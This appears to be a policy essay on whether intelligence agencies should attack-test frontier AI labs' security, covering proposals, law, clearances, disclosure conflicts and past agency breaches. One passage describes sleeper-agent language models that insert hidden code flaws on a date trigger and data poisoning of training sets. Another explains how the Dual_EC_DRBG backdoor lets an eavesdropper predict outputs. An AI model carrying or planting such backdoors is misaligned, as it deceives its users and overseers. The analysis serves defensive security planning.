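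The lack of public evidence is more informative for some agencies than for others. AISI publishes many of its results, and OpenAI described what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. If either agency had attacked a lab's servers, somebody would probably have mentioned it, so their silence is fairly good evidence that they haven't. The NSA would probably classify such a test and might forbid the lab to discuss it, so its silence is very weak evidence about whether it has tested a lab, and no evidence about whether the lab kept it out.

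## What have people proposed that agencies do?

Most published plans for protecting American AI labs from foreign spies would have government agencies advise the labs, not attack them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes furthest, proposing that the country's best hackers and spies attack the labs four times a year.

### Plans to attack the labs

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, published a plan through the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Under the plan, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against the labs. Their teams would use zero-days, break into buildings and deceive employees, and would start some tests with an insider's login. The labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

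Nevo argues that companies won't spend enough on security on their own because they would suffer only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, it wouldn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime. A lab that spent heavily on security could also fall behind rivals that didn't.

This is the only one of the main plans that clearly provides for OC5 methods. An OC5 operation can last several years, but a quarterly exercise lasts three months at most. Testing five labs every quarter would take 20 operations a year, which looks feasible at OC4 on RAND's estimates. But testing each lab even once at OC5 might take all the OC5 operations the United States can run in a year. The agencies could save effort by starting inside the lab's network, or they could run one long campaign against each lab in turn.

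Nevo does not say what law would permit the attacks, who would receive the findings or whether the public would learn anything. The exercises are a small part of a plan that also includes government-owned data centres built to SL5, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a second Institute for Progress plan, addresses the narrower danger of sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, makes them misbehave. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to put hidden flaws in computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A state might create a sleeper agent by tampering with a lab's training data.

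Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot run by a new AI Security Office under the defence and commerce departments. Testers would plant harmless data in training sources to see whether defenders noticed. They would also test the labs' own defences by trying to reach their systems and model weights.

Two teams would work on each task, with $10 million per team, the budget RAND gives an OC4 operation. However, they would have only about three months between getting the money and carrying out the exercise, which the office would schedule in advance. Most of the suggested attackers are commercial firms such as Mandiant and Trail of Bits, though the list also includes the NSA's AI Security Center. The pilot could be a good test of defences against hacking, but it would fall well short of an OC5 operation.

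### Standards and inspections

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, examined seven American schemes that enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Schemes did worse when they had weak leadership, unclear or poorly designed rules, poor checks or poor enforcement. The study sketches four options for AI:

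- **Mandatory standards.** A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers of high-risk models, and government testers would attack their systems. The institute could penalise a developer or suspend its operations.
- **Conditions for federal buyers.** Developers that wanted to sell to the government would have to pass an outside audit.
- **Industry certification.** Developers would agree on shared standards, and a consortium would certify those that met them.
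- **Voluntary cooperation.** Developers would regulate themselves, but the government would give them more intelligence and wider access to its penetration tests and staff vetting.

Mitch and colleagues rate mandatory standards as the most secure option and the most burdensome for industry. They say the choice of option depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI will become. The mandatory standards are meant to stop state attackers, but an ordinary government penetration test wouldn't show that they work. To imitate an OC5 attacker, the Commerce Department would need people and tools from an agency like the NSA.

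In the War on the Rocks commentary *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes strict rules for high-risk models and almost none for low-risk ones. Developers of high-risk models would use data centres that the government audits, their staff would need security clearances, and the law would treat their models and methods as state secrets. Arnold cites the consultancy Gladstone AI as reporting that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. That is a good reason to test data centres by attacking them, but Arnold proposes only auditing them.

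### Advice and shared intelligence

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American leaders do. It asks the intelligence agencies to warn labs about attacks, and CISA, the NSA and the FBI to publish voluntary guidelines. It also proposes that the President declare AI a critical infrastructure sector and choose an agency to support it. It does not propose test attacks.

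In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA offer frontier labs the voluntary threat detection it already offers some other companies. They also propose that the NSA and CISA use AI for large-scale red-teaming on federal networks, not at the labs.

The labs have mostly asked for help of this kind. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic requested classified channels for sharing intelligence and faster clearances for industry staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed a law requiring labs to disclose their safety evaluations and plans for reducing risks. Arnold replied that disclosure cannot stop a foreign spy. Outsiders could still learn from it which attackers a lab had planned for. None of these proposals would have an agency test a lab's defenses by attacking it.

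### Bills in Congress

In June 2025 two Republicans and two Democrats in the U.S. Congress introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". NSA staff would interview experts, visit labs and publish general advice, with sensitive details in a classified annex. They would also describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside a secure government facility. The Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, left out the hypothetical project but added classified briefing materials for service providers.

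Congress passed a narrower version in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states, but does not require it to test anyone. The law sets no deadline and lets the NSA decide who receives the guidance and companies decide whether to help.

In August, a Senate committee sent the full U.S. Congress an intelligence bill for 2027 that would create a three-year pilot in which the NSA shares threat intelligence with AI developers. Taking part would not count as government certification, so a lab could not present it as proof of good security. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also describes a research test-bed at the NSA where outside researchers could test models before release. A rival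 bill from the House Intelligence Committee (2026) would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand its role.

A bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, its own legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the centre run voluntary classified evaluations and assess protections against threats such as tampering and supply-chain attacks. This might cover part of a lab's own defences. But the bill authorises only $20 million a year for the centre, compared with the $84 million or more that Rosen and Covino recommend.

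Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in September, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The bill would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons, but it would not test the labs' own defences. Another draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire licensed private auditors, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The auditors would check whether developers followed the bill's transparency rules.

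| Proposal | Agency | Advice or attack, and whether required | Legal basis | Who receives the findings | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA | Attack; repairs required | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miyazono | New AI Security Office | Attack, mostly by contractors; voluntary | Agreement between two departments | The office and its overseers | Summaries of the possible attacks and defences |
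| Mitch and colleagues, mandatory option | New Commerce institute | Inspection and attack; required | New law | The institute | Failures to comply |
| Arnold | Not specified | Audit; required for high-risk models | Not specified | Not specified | Probably very little |
| The Cipher Brief | CISA, NSA, FBI and a lead agency | Advice; voluntary | Partly a presidential designation | Labs receive intelligence | Guidelines |
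| Rosen and Covino | NSA | Threat detection; voluntary | Existing NSA partnerships | Not specified | Not specified |
| House playbook bill | NSA | Advice; voluntary | New law | Congress and industry | A public version |
| Senate intelligence bill | NSA | Shared intelligence; voluntary | New law | Participating companies | No publication required |
| House Science Committee bill | CAISI | Evaluation; voluntary | New law | CAISI | Results CAISI chooses to publish; company data only with consent |
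| American AI Security Act, as described by Mills | NSA | Model tests; required | New law | NSA | – |

### How could an agency lawfully attack a company?

The simplest legal basis for an agency to test a lab's security is the lab's consent, though consent covers only the lab's own systems, just as it would if a private firm ran the test. Without consent, the intelligence exemption in America's main anti-hacking law would not be enough, because the Constitution still protects companies from unreasonable government searches. An agreement between two departments, such as the one Miyazono proposes, could fund a red team but could not override that protection.

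Congress could make tests compulsory. Since 2005 it has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stage mock attacks at certain nuclear sites at least every three years. But AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, don't need a licence. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four industries as so closely regulated that looser rules on government inspections apply, and AI is not among them. A lab might therefore win the right to object in court before a compulsory test, which would warn its defenders that one was coming. The government could avoid much of this problem by making consent to surprise tests a condition of its contracts, but that would cover only labs that want those contracts.

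Intelligence agencies face further limits at home. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA "internal security functions". Executive Order 12333, which sets the main presidential rules for intelligence work, generally allows only the FBI to search property in the United States without consent. It also bars the CIA from electronic surveillance there, except for purposes such as training and testing.

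The order generally requires anyone who joins an American organisation undercover for an intelligence agency to tell suitable officials there who they work for. A CIA officer could therefore probably pose as a new employee if the lab's leaders knew, but government lawyers would have to approve the plan. The FBI might be better suited to testing defences against human spies, since catching foreign spies in the United States is already its job.

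Users' data is harder to handle because labs store private conversations with many millions of people who have not agreed to any test. Federal law restricts what communications companies can give the government without a legal order, but how fully that law covers chats with an AI is unsettled. Testers should avoid real conversations and try to steal marked fake ones instead. If they see real ones by accident, they should delete them and tell the lab.

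The lab and the agency would have to agree on written rules before the attack began. These rules of engagement should settle at least:

- which systems, buildings and people are off limits
- who can stop the test at any hour
- what the testers do if they discover a real intruder
- whether they will report evidence of a crime, as intelligence agencies sometimes must
- how an outsider will check that they have removed all their tools.

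The Senate intelligence bill could also restrict private firms that use government intelligence to test a lab's security by attacking it. Section 613 would stop intelligence agencies from supporting "offensive cyber operations" by private organisations unless an agency supervised the operation or the President authorised it. The senators probably wanted to stop companies from hacking foreign targets with government help. But the bill defines such an operation as activity affecting a system that the attacker does not own or lawfully operate, with no exception for cases where the target consents. Read literally, this definition covers a firm that a lab has hired to attack the lab's own systems. An agency could still help a firm that worked on the agency's behalf and under its supervision, but the test would then be less independent of the government.

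### Clearances and foreign staff

Testers and lab staff would need clearances to learn secret methods, and in early 2025 a Top Secret clearance typically took about eight months. A lab that wanted to store classified reports would usually need its own clearance too, and the government would examine the lab's foreign owners and investors. Nevo wants faster clearances for key staff. Rosen and Covino want a reserve of experts who already have clearances and can be called up when needed. The reserve would help with occasional tests, but probably not with four a year at every lab.

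Arnold would require clearances for staff working on high-risk models. In a later stage of Miyazono's plan, lab staff who handle training data, algorithms or models would undergo the kind of background investigation used for Top Secret clearances. But clearances are generally open only to American citizens, and if labs had to move foreign researchers off this work, they could lose much of the talent that gives them their lead. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States.

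The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed how disruptive rules based on nationality can be. According to Mills, they covered even the company's foreign employees in the United States, and the Commerce Department did not fully lift them until 30 June.

A lab could avoid most of this by clearing only the few people who need to know how the attack worked. The agency could give everyone else an unclassified instruction, such as to replace a particular component. The Senate bill would similarly have the NSA prepare shareable versions of its intelligence. Staff with access to the weights could undergo background checks without needing clearances. As a precedent, Nevo points to nuclear rules, which let operators vet foreign workers as well as Americans. This approach would not help if engineers had to understand a secret method to repair the weakness, or if the only engineer who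 could repair it was a foreigner.

### Delay, control and favouritism

A lab racing to release a model may worry that government testers will delay the release. Nevo replies that the United States can develop stronger defences now and decide later when to use them. Agencies could also test a lab's servers on a fixed timetable unconnected to its releases. A serious finding would still take engineers away from other work, and Nevo wants quick repairs to be compulsory. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could be especially hard on small companies.

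Labs also have reason to fear that letting officials test their security will lead to officials deciding what they can sell. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished White House framework as a "de facto" licensing system for models. A bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Neither measure depends on red-teaming a lab, but a test that found many embarrassing weaknesses would give officials another reason to intervene.

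The House Science Committee's bill would bar governments from using information a company provides to regulate that company's related activities. This would encourage labs to cooperate, but officials might then know about a dangerous weakness and be unable to make the lab fix it. A better rule would let officials order the lab to repair that weakness but not use the finding to control its other business. That limit would be hard to enforce, because a lab might never know why an official had delayed its next model.

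Government help could also favour some companies over others. The Senate bill forbids the NSA to choose participants in a way that gives any of them a competitive advantage. But the intelligence-sharing pilot is open only to developers that supply the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department, so a lab that declined to work for either would get no warnings through it, even if spies were targeting its weights.

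Another problem is that Miyazono's list of possible testers includes competing AI developers. It puts a security team from Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, among the attackers, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the defenders. No lab should have to show its weaknesses to a competitor, so the government could keep developers out of tests of their rivals. It could also reduce favouritism by testing every lab above a published threshold and telling all of them about flaws they are likely to share.

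## Can an agency that spies be trusted to assess labs?

The NSA and GCHQ could probably test a lab against spies better than anyone else, because they do the same kind of spying themselves. The argument against letting them do it has two premises:

1. An agency that hacks foreign targets gains when software flaws stay secret, because it can go on using them.
2. Whoever assesses a lab has to tell the lab about every flaw it finds.

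If both are true, the agency will sometimes benefit from leaving a flaw out of its report. A private tester who wants to keep a client has a similar temptation, but an agency can classify its reasons, so outsiders are less likely to find out.

The second premise holds if the point of the test is to make the lab safer. An agency could truthfully tell a regulator that it had breached the lab's security without telling anyone how. That would be useful to the regulator, but the lab couldn't fix the weakness, and a foreign service might find it too.

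The first premise is true of some flaws and not others.

| What the testers find | What the agency gains by keeping quiet |
|---|---|
| A mistake peculiar to the lab, such as an administrator's password on a shared drive | Usually nothing |
| An unknown flaw in software that foreign targets also run | A way into those targets |
| A weakness that the agency can exploit only by a secret method | The method stays secret |

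CISA's team in SILENTSHIELD got in mostly through ordinary mistakes, and so did the testers of British financial firms. The conflict of interest would therefore affect only a small share of what an agency found at a typical organisation. The share would be larger at a well-defended lab, and the affected findings are the reason a lab would want an intelligence agency to test it.

An agency that wants to spy on a lab or its users may not report the weaknesses it finds. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres overseas. Google had not finished encrypting those links, and an NSA team assessing its security at the time would have had a reason not to point this out.

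If an agency found 90% of the routes into a lab but concealed one in ten of those it found, a clean report would lower the chance that a route exists from the 80% used earlier to 43%. A clean report from a candid agency would lower it to 29%, and one from an honest tester who finds only 30% of routes would lower it to 74%. On these invented figures, the agency would have to hide two thirds of its findings before its clean reports were as uninformative as the weaker tester's. But the agency would hide the routes it thought worth using, and other states might well want to use the same ones.

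### Dual_EC_DRBG

The most damaging evidence against the NSA comes from its work as a security adviser. In 2006 NIST, the civilian agency that writes US encryption standards, approved four ways of generating random numbers. Encryption depends on these numbers, and anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. The NSA had written one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG.

This generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer does this easily, but it can't practically work backwards from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and works as follows:

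1. It multiplies *Q* by *s*, drops 16 bits from the horizontal coordinate of the result, and outputs the rest.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of that result as its next secret number.
3. An eavesdropper who sees the output can try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, which leaves a short list of candidates for the point *sQ*.
4. This is normally useless. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, and so the next secret number. The eavesdropper can then predict everything the generator will produce.

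Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone knew *d*, and the NSA had not explained how it chose the points. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that Snowden's documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the generator and later dropped it from the standard. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

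Nobody has published *d*, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial, though strong. The weakness also put other people at risk. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used the generator in its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2012 intruders replaced that *Q* with their own, which could have let them read customers' encrypted traffic.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the exploit produced very good intelligence. One former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite".

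The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had taken the tool (the next section covers the theft). Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to spread to some 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals. Installing the fix promptly might have protected these computers, but their owners would have had years to do it, instead of two months, if the NSA had told Microsoft earlier.

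This is good evidence for the first premise. The NSA benefited from keeping the flaw secret, while most of the risk fell on people who didn't know about it, including any lab that ran Windows during those five years.

Keeping a flaw secret is now less worthwhile. RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days each year, which would give a flaw about a 75% chance of staying undisclosed for five years. If AI agents raised the rate to 50% a year (an invented figure), that chance would fall to about 3%. Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep because AI will soon discover so many. They also note that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some of the most dangerous flaws.

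### Evidence in the NSA's favour

In January 2020 the NSA publicly took credit for reporting a flaw in Windows that let attackers make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company. In 2021 it reported serious flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. All of these flaws could have been very useful for spying. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a remark that the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws.

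In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used those flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the undisclosed ones were. EternalBlue would have been one flaw in the other 9%, so the percentage is little help in judging the cases that matter most.

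The NSA also supports disclosure by others. In July 2026 it joined CISA and agencies in Japan and the Netherlands in publishing advice on working with researchers who report flaws (NSA, 2026). This is weaker evidence, since the advice requires the NSA's hackers to give up very little.

The NSA supplied the "seeds" for a US standard adopted in 2000, which were starting numbers from which anyone could calculate the standard's elliptic curves. It never explained where the seeds came from, and some cryptographers feared that it had tried a great many until it found one that gave a curve with a secret weakness. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that cleared up this suspicion.

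Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that one of its internal models took less than half an hour to trace the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. This origin makes a back door much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he had reproduced the result.

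So the NSA supplied numbers for two standards and for years explained neither set. It probably sabotaged only one of the standards. An honest assessment of a lab could arouse the same suspicion, and the lab's customers might not learn for decades that it was unfounded.

### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

Since the Dual_EC_DRBG affair the government has published rules for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The process goes roughly like this:

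1. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat that handles submissions, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.
2. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object, as the law firm Wiley explains in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*.
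3. The agencies try to reach a consensus. A review board drawn from ten departments and agencies, with no members from the private sector, ratifies their decision or votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If it chooses to keep the flaw, it looks at the decision again every year.

The board weighs a flaw's value to spies and police against the danger to everyone who uses the product, along with commercial and diplomatic effects. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had previously decided to keep secret. It didn't say how many it was still keeping secret.

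The process would do little to protect an AI lab. It covers newly discovered flaws in products and systems but not poor configuration, which probably accounts for much of what a red team would find. If the NSA found that a lab's administrator had too much access, the process would not require it to tell the lab.

Agencies can also keep some flaws out of the process. Threatpost reported that Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected to exceptions for "partner agreements and sensitive operations". He told Dark Reading that non-disclosure agreements were reportedly very common in this area (*White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*). Snowden criticised the same loophole, according to International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*.

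This exception could cause trouble even in a test that everyone entered in good faith. Before showing the NSA anything, a lab would want it to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the testers then found a flaw in a cloud product that every lab uses, the agreement might limit whom the NSA could tell. The lab and the agency should therefore agree beforehand that flaws in other companies' products will be reported to those companies.

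One existing rule would be worth copying. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) says that the NSA must submit any flaw reported in a government-built product it has certified. If the NSA vouched for a lab, a similar rule could require it to tell the lab about any weakness it later learned of.

### The NSA as a customer

The NSA also wants the labs' products. Its deputy director has said it wants access to every model, and it is already trying out Mythos against foreign networks. This gives the agency a good reason to protect the weights from theft, since a hacking tool is less useful once an adversary has it too. But an agency that relied on a model might hesitate to publish a finding that would take the model out of service. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA have already had such an interruption, losing access to Mythos 5 for a time during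 the export-control dispute.

The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. A judge temporarily blocked parts of the designation, and the NSA obtained exemptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models.

If the NSA now gave Anthropic a bad report, some people would suspect the Pentagon of punishing the company. If the report were good, others would point out that the agency uses Mythos. The testers might be honest in both cases, but readers couldn't confirm it, and a competitor such as OpenAI would have reason to complain.

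A June directive encourages agencies to buy AI from several suppliers, which should make the NSA less dependent on any one lab. Which labs the agency tested first and how much effort it put into testing each one would still matter. Using the same test plan for every lab would help, if someone outside the NSA checked that the testers had followed it.

### The pause in cryptography research

In late 2026 the NSA had a dispute with the labs over what the labs should research. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had also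 paused, in November, and that Anthropic had done little such work since October.

Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering further rules. Under these rules, people doing sensitive cryptography research at AI companies would need security clearances, and the NSA would get a "first look" at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

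Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They cited with approval an argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, though they did not mention a pause.

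The NSA said three days later that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (quoted in Lotz). It did not say whether it had asked the labs to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial and the reports could both be accurate if the NSA thinks that pausing one kind of research doesn't slow technology in general. The NSA probably did make a request, since several news organisations reported one, but its exact terms are much less certain.

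OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sound coerced when he told a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies did such work and "who sees what when". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

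The proposal fits the first premise well, since a code-breaking agency that saw new weaknesses first could use them before anyone else fixed them. But the NSA's public warning of 2 December is evidence against that premise, because the agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that the labs say don't share these weaknesses. If it had cared only about reading other people's messages, it would have done better to say nothing.

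The warning was still hard for outsiders to use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice. In a joint statement on the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, but someone who read only one would have come away with a different impression depending on which it was.

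*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' cryptography work. A report that a lab had weak defences would therefore strengthen the case for stopping its cryptography research. The NSA, which would write the report, might want that research stopped for other reasons. A lab that needed a good report would also find it harder to refuse the agency's requests.

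### Possible remedies

A civilian agency could take charge of the tests, with NSA staff doing the attacking. It would choose the targets, receive the findings as the testers made them and decide what to publish. But NIST, also a civilian agency, was formally in charge when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG. Outside experts who reviewed the affair in 2014 concluded that NIST needed enough cryptographers of its own to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff, would likewise need enough experienced hackers of its own. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June, so it isn't entirely neutral.

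Civilian bodies could more easily take over reporting flaws in shared software. The Treasury oversees Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse that coordinates the checking, disclosure and repair of flaws found by AI, according to Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The White House has also worked with Carnegie Mellon University on a system for distributing such reports, according to Johnson. Testers could send the flaws they find at a lab directly to either one. The June executive order does not require this. *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that it specifies how agencies should measure a model's ability to find flaws, but not how the flaws should reach defenders.

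Another remedy is to separate the people who attack foreign targets from those who assess labs. A review group appointed by President Obama recommended in 2013 that the NSA's defensive arm become a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates in 2016, though it created a new Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. With full separation, the assessors would gradually lose touch with current methods of attack, and knowledge of those methods is the reason for using the NSA at all.

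A one-way barrier would have fewer drawbacks. The NSA's attackers could teach its assessors their methods, but the assessors would not be allowed to pass back anything they learned about a lab, its software or its users. Staff who had assessed a lab could also stay out of foreign operations for a year or two. But a lab would have to take the NSA's word that the barrier was working.

A duty to disclose would address the conflict most directly. The law or the contract could require testers to tell the lab about every weakness they find or use, with no exception for intelligence value, and to tell the vendor about flaws in its product within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days. The NSA would respond by not using its best zero-days, which would make the test less realistic. To compensate, it could start its testers further inside the lab's systems and state in the report where it had done so, so that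 the lab would know which defences had not really been tested.

Someone would still have to check that the testers were obeying the rule. Congress's intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general can see classified reports, but those reports would omit any flaw that a tester noticed and never wrote down. The lab could log everything the testers did on its network and give the log to these overseers. If the testers spent two days on a server that their report never mentioned, the overseers could ask why.

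The overseer could also have the lab plant a few weaknesses and see whether the testers report them. This would catch carelessness but probably not deliberate concealment, because the NSA has no reason to hide a planted mistake that exists at only one lab.

### Britain's arrangement

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the conflict between spying and defending is built into it. Its defenders can learn from GCHQ's hackers every day, but a company that asks the NCSC for help also lets in part of an intelligence agency.

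In 2018, Britain published its own rules for disclosing flaws. Like the American rules, they default to disclosure, but they give the defenders more influence. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that decides the hardest cases, and a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees the process. But the chief executive works within GCHQ, and the rules exempt flaws that a foreign partner has shared after its own similar review.

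In May 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have spread from computer to computer as WannaCry had. The flaw would have been very useful to GCHQ for spying. Its disclosure is about the best public evidence that British defenders sometimes succeed in getting such flaws fixed rather than kept secret, but outsiders don't know how often they fail.

Britain has also let GCHQ supervise the assessment of a private company. From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared British staff examined its equipment. The head of the NCSC chaired the centre's oversight board, which reported publicly in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. So an intelligence agency can help produce a critical public report despite the secrecy. But the NCSC already considered Huawei a high-risk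 supplier, and GCHQ might find it harder to criticise a company whose models it relied on.

AISI is a civilian body with close ties to the labs, and the NCSC has already helped it with Zero Energy. AISI could commission a test of Google DeepMind's defences and use the NCSC's attackers to run it. American labs might be more reluctant to let GCHQ in. According to Snowden's documents, GCHQ hacked Belgacom, the main telecoms company in Belgium, a British ally.

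## Do the agencies' own breaches disqualify them?

Even if an agency told a lab about every weakness it found, the lab could still be harmed if somebody stole the agency's notes. American intelligence agencies have lost secrets several times since 2013, including some of their best hacking tools, so a lab has reason to hesitate before letting an agency compile a list of the lab's worst weaknesses.

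### What the agencies lost

| Breach | Who took the material | Kind of system | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2013 | A contractor at the NSA | Classified | Estimated 1.5 million documents |
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Outside hackers | Unclassified | Records on about 22 million people |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | Unknown | Unknown | A collection of NSA hacking tools |
| Vault 7, 2016–17 | A CIA employee | Classified | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes |
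| Open-source intelligence system, 2026 | Outside hackers | Unclassified | Not public |

Edward Snowden had access to the NSA's files as part of his job. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that he took 1.5 million documents, but the number is uncertain. Common Dreams (2016) quotes Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time of the leak, as saying the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". If a lab's test report had been among those files, the NSA might not have been able to tell the lab whether Snowden had taken it.

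Hackers whom American officials linked to China used a contractor's stolen login to break into the Office of Personnel Management, which handles personnel matters for the US government and is not a spy agency. They took millions of background-check forms, which list people's relatives, debts and foreign contacts. Lab staff who applied for security clearances would have to give the government the same kind of information, which a foreign recruiter would want.

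In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, the group that later released EternalBlue, began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA, and nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Two NSA insiders had taken large amounts of classified material home, but neither man's files are known to have reached the Shadow Brokers. Harold Martin, a contractor, removed about 50 terabytes, but the group kept posting signed messages while he was in custody. Nghia Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit, received a 66-month sentence, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*.

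The CIA's loss is much better documented, because part of its internal review became public. In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had stolen them a year earlier from the network where the agency developed its tools. A court later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. Staff on that network shared administrators' passwords, had indefinite access to old data, and faced no effective controls on portable drives. The CIA also didn't monitor what users did on the network, so the reviewers' highest estimate of the loss was almost 190 times their lowest.

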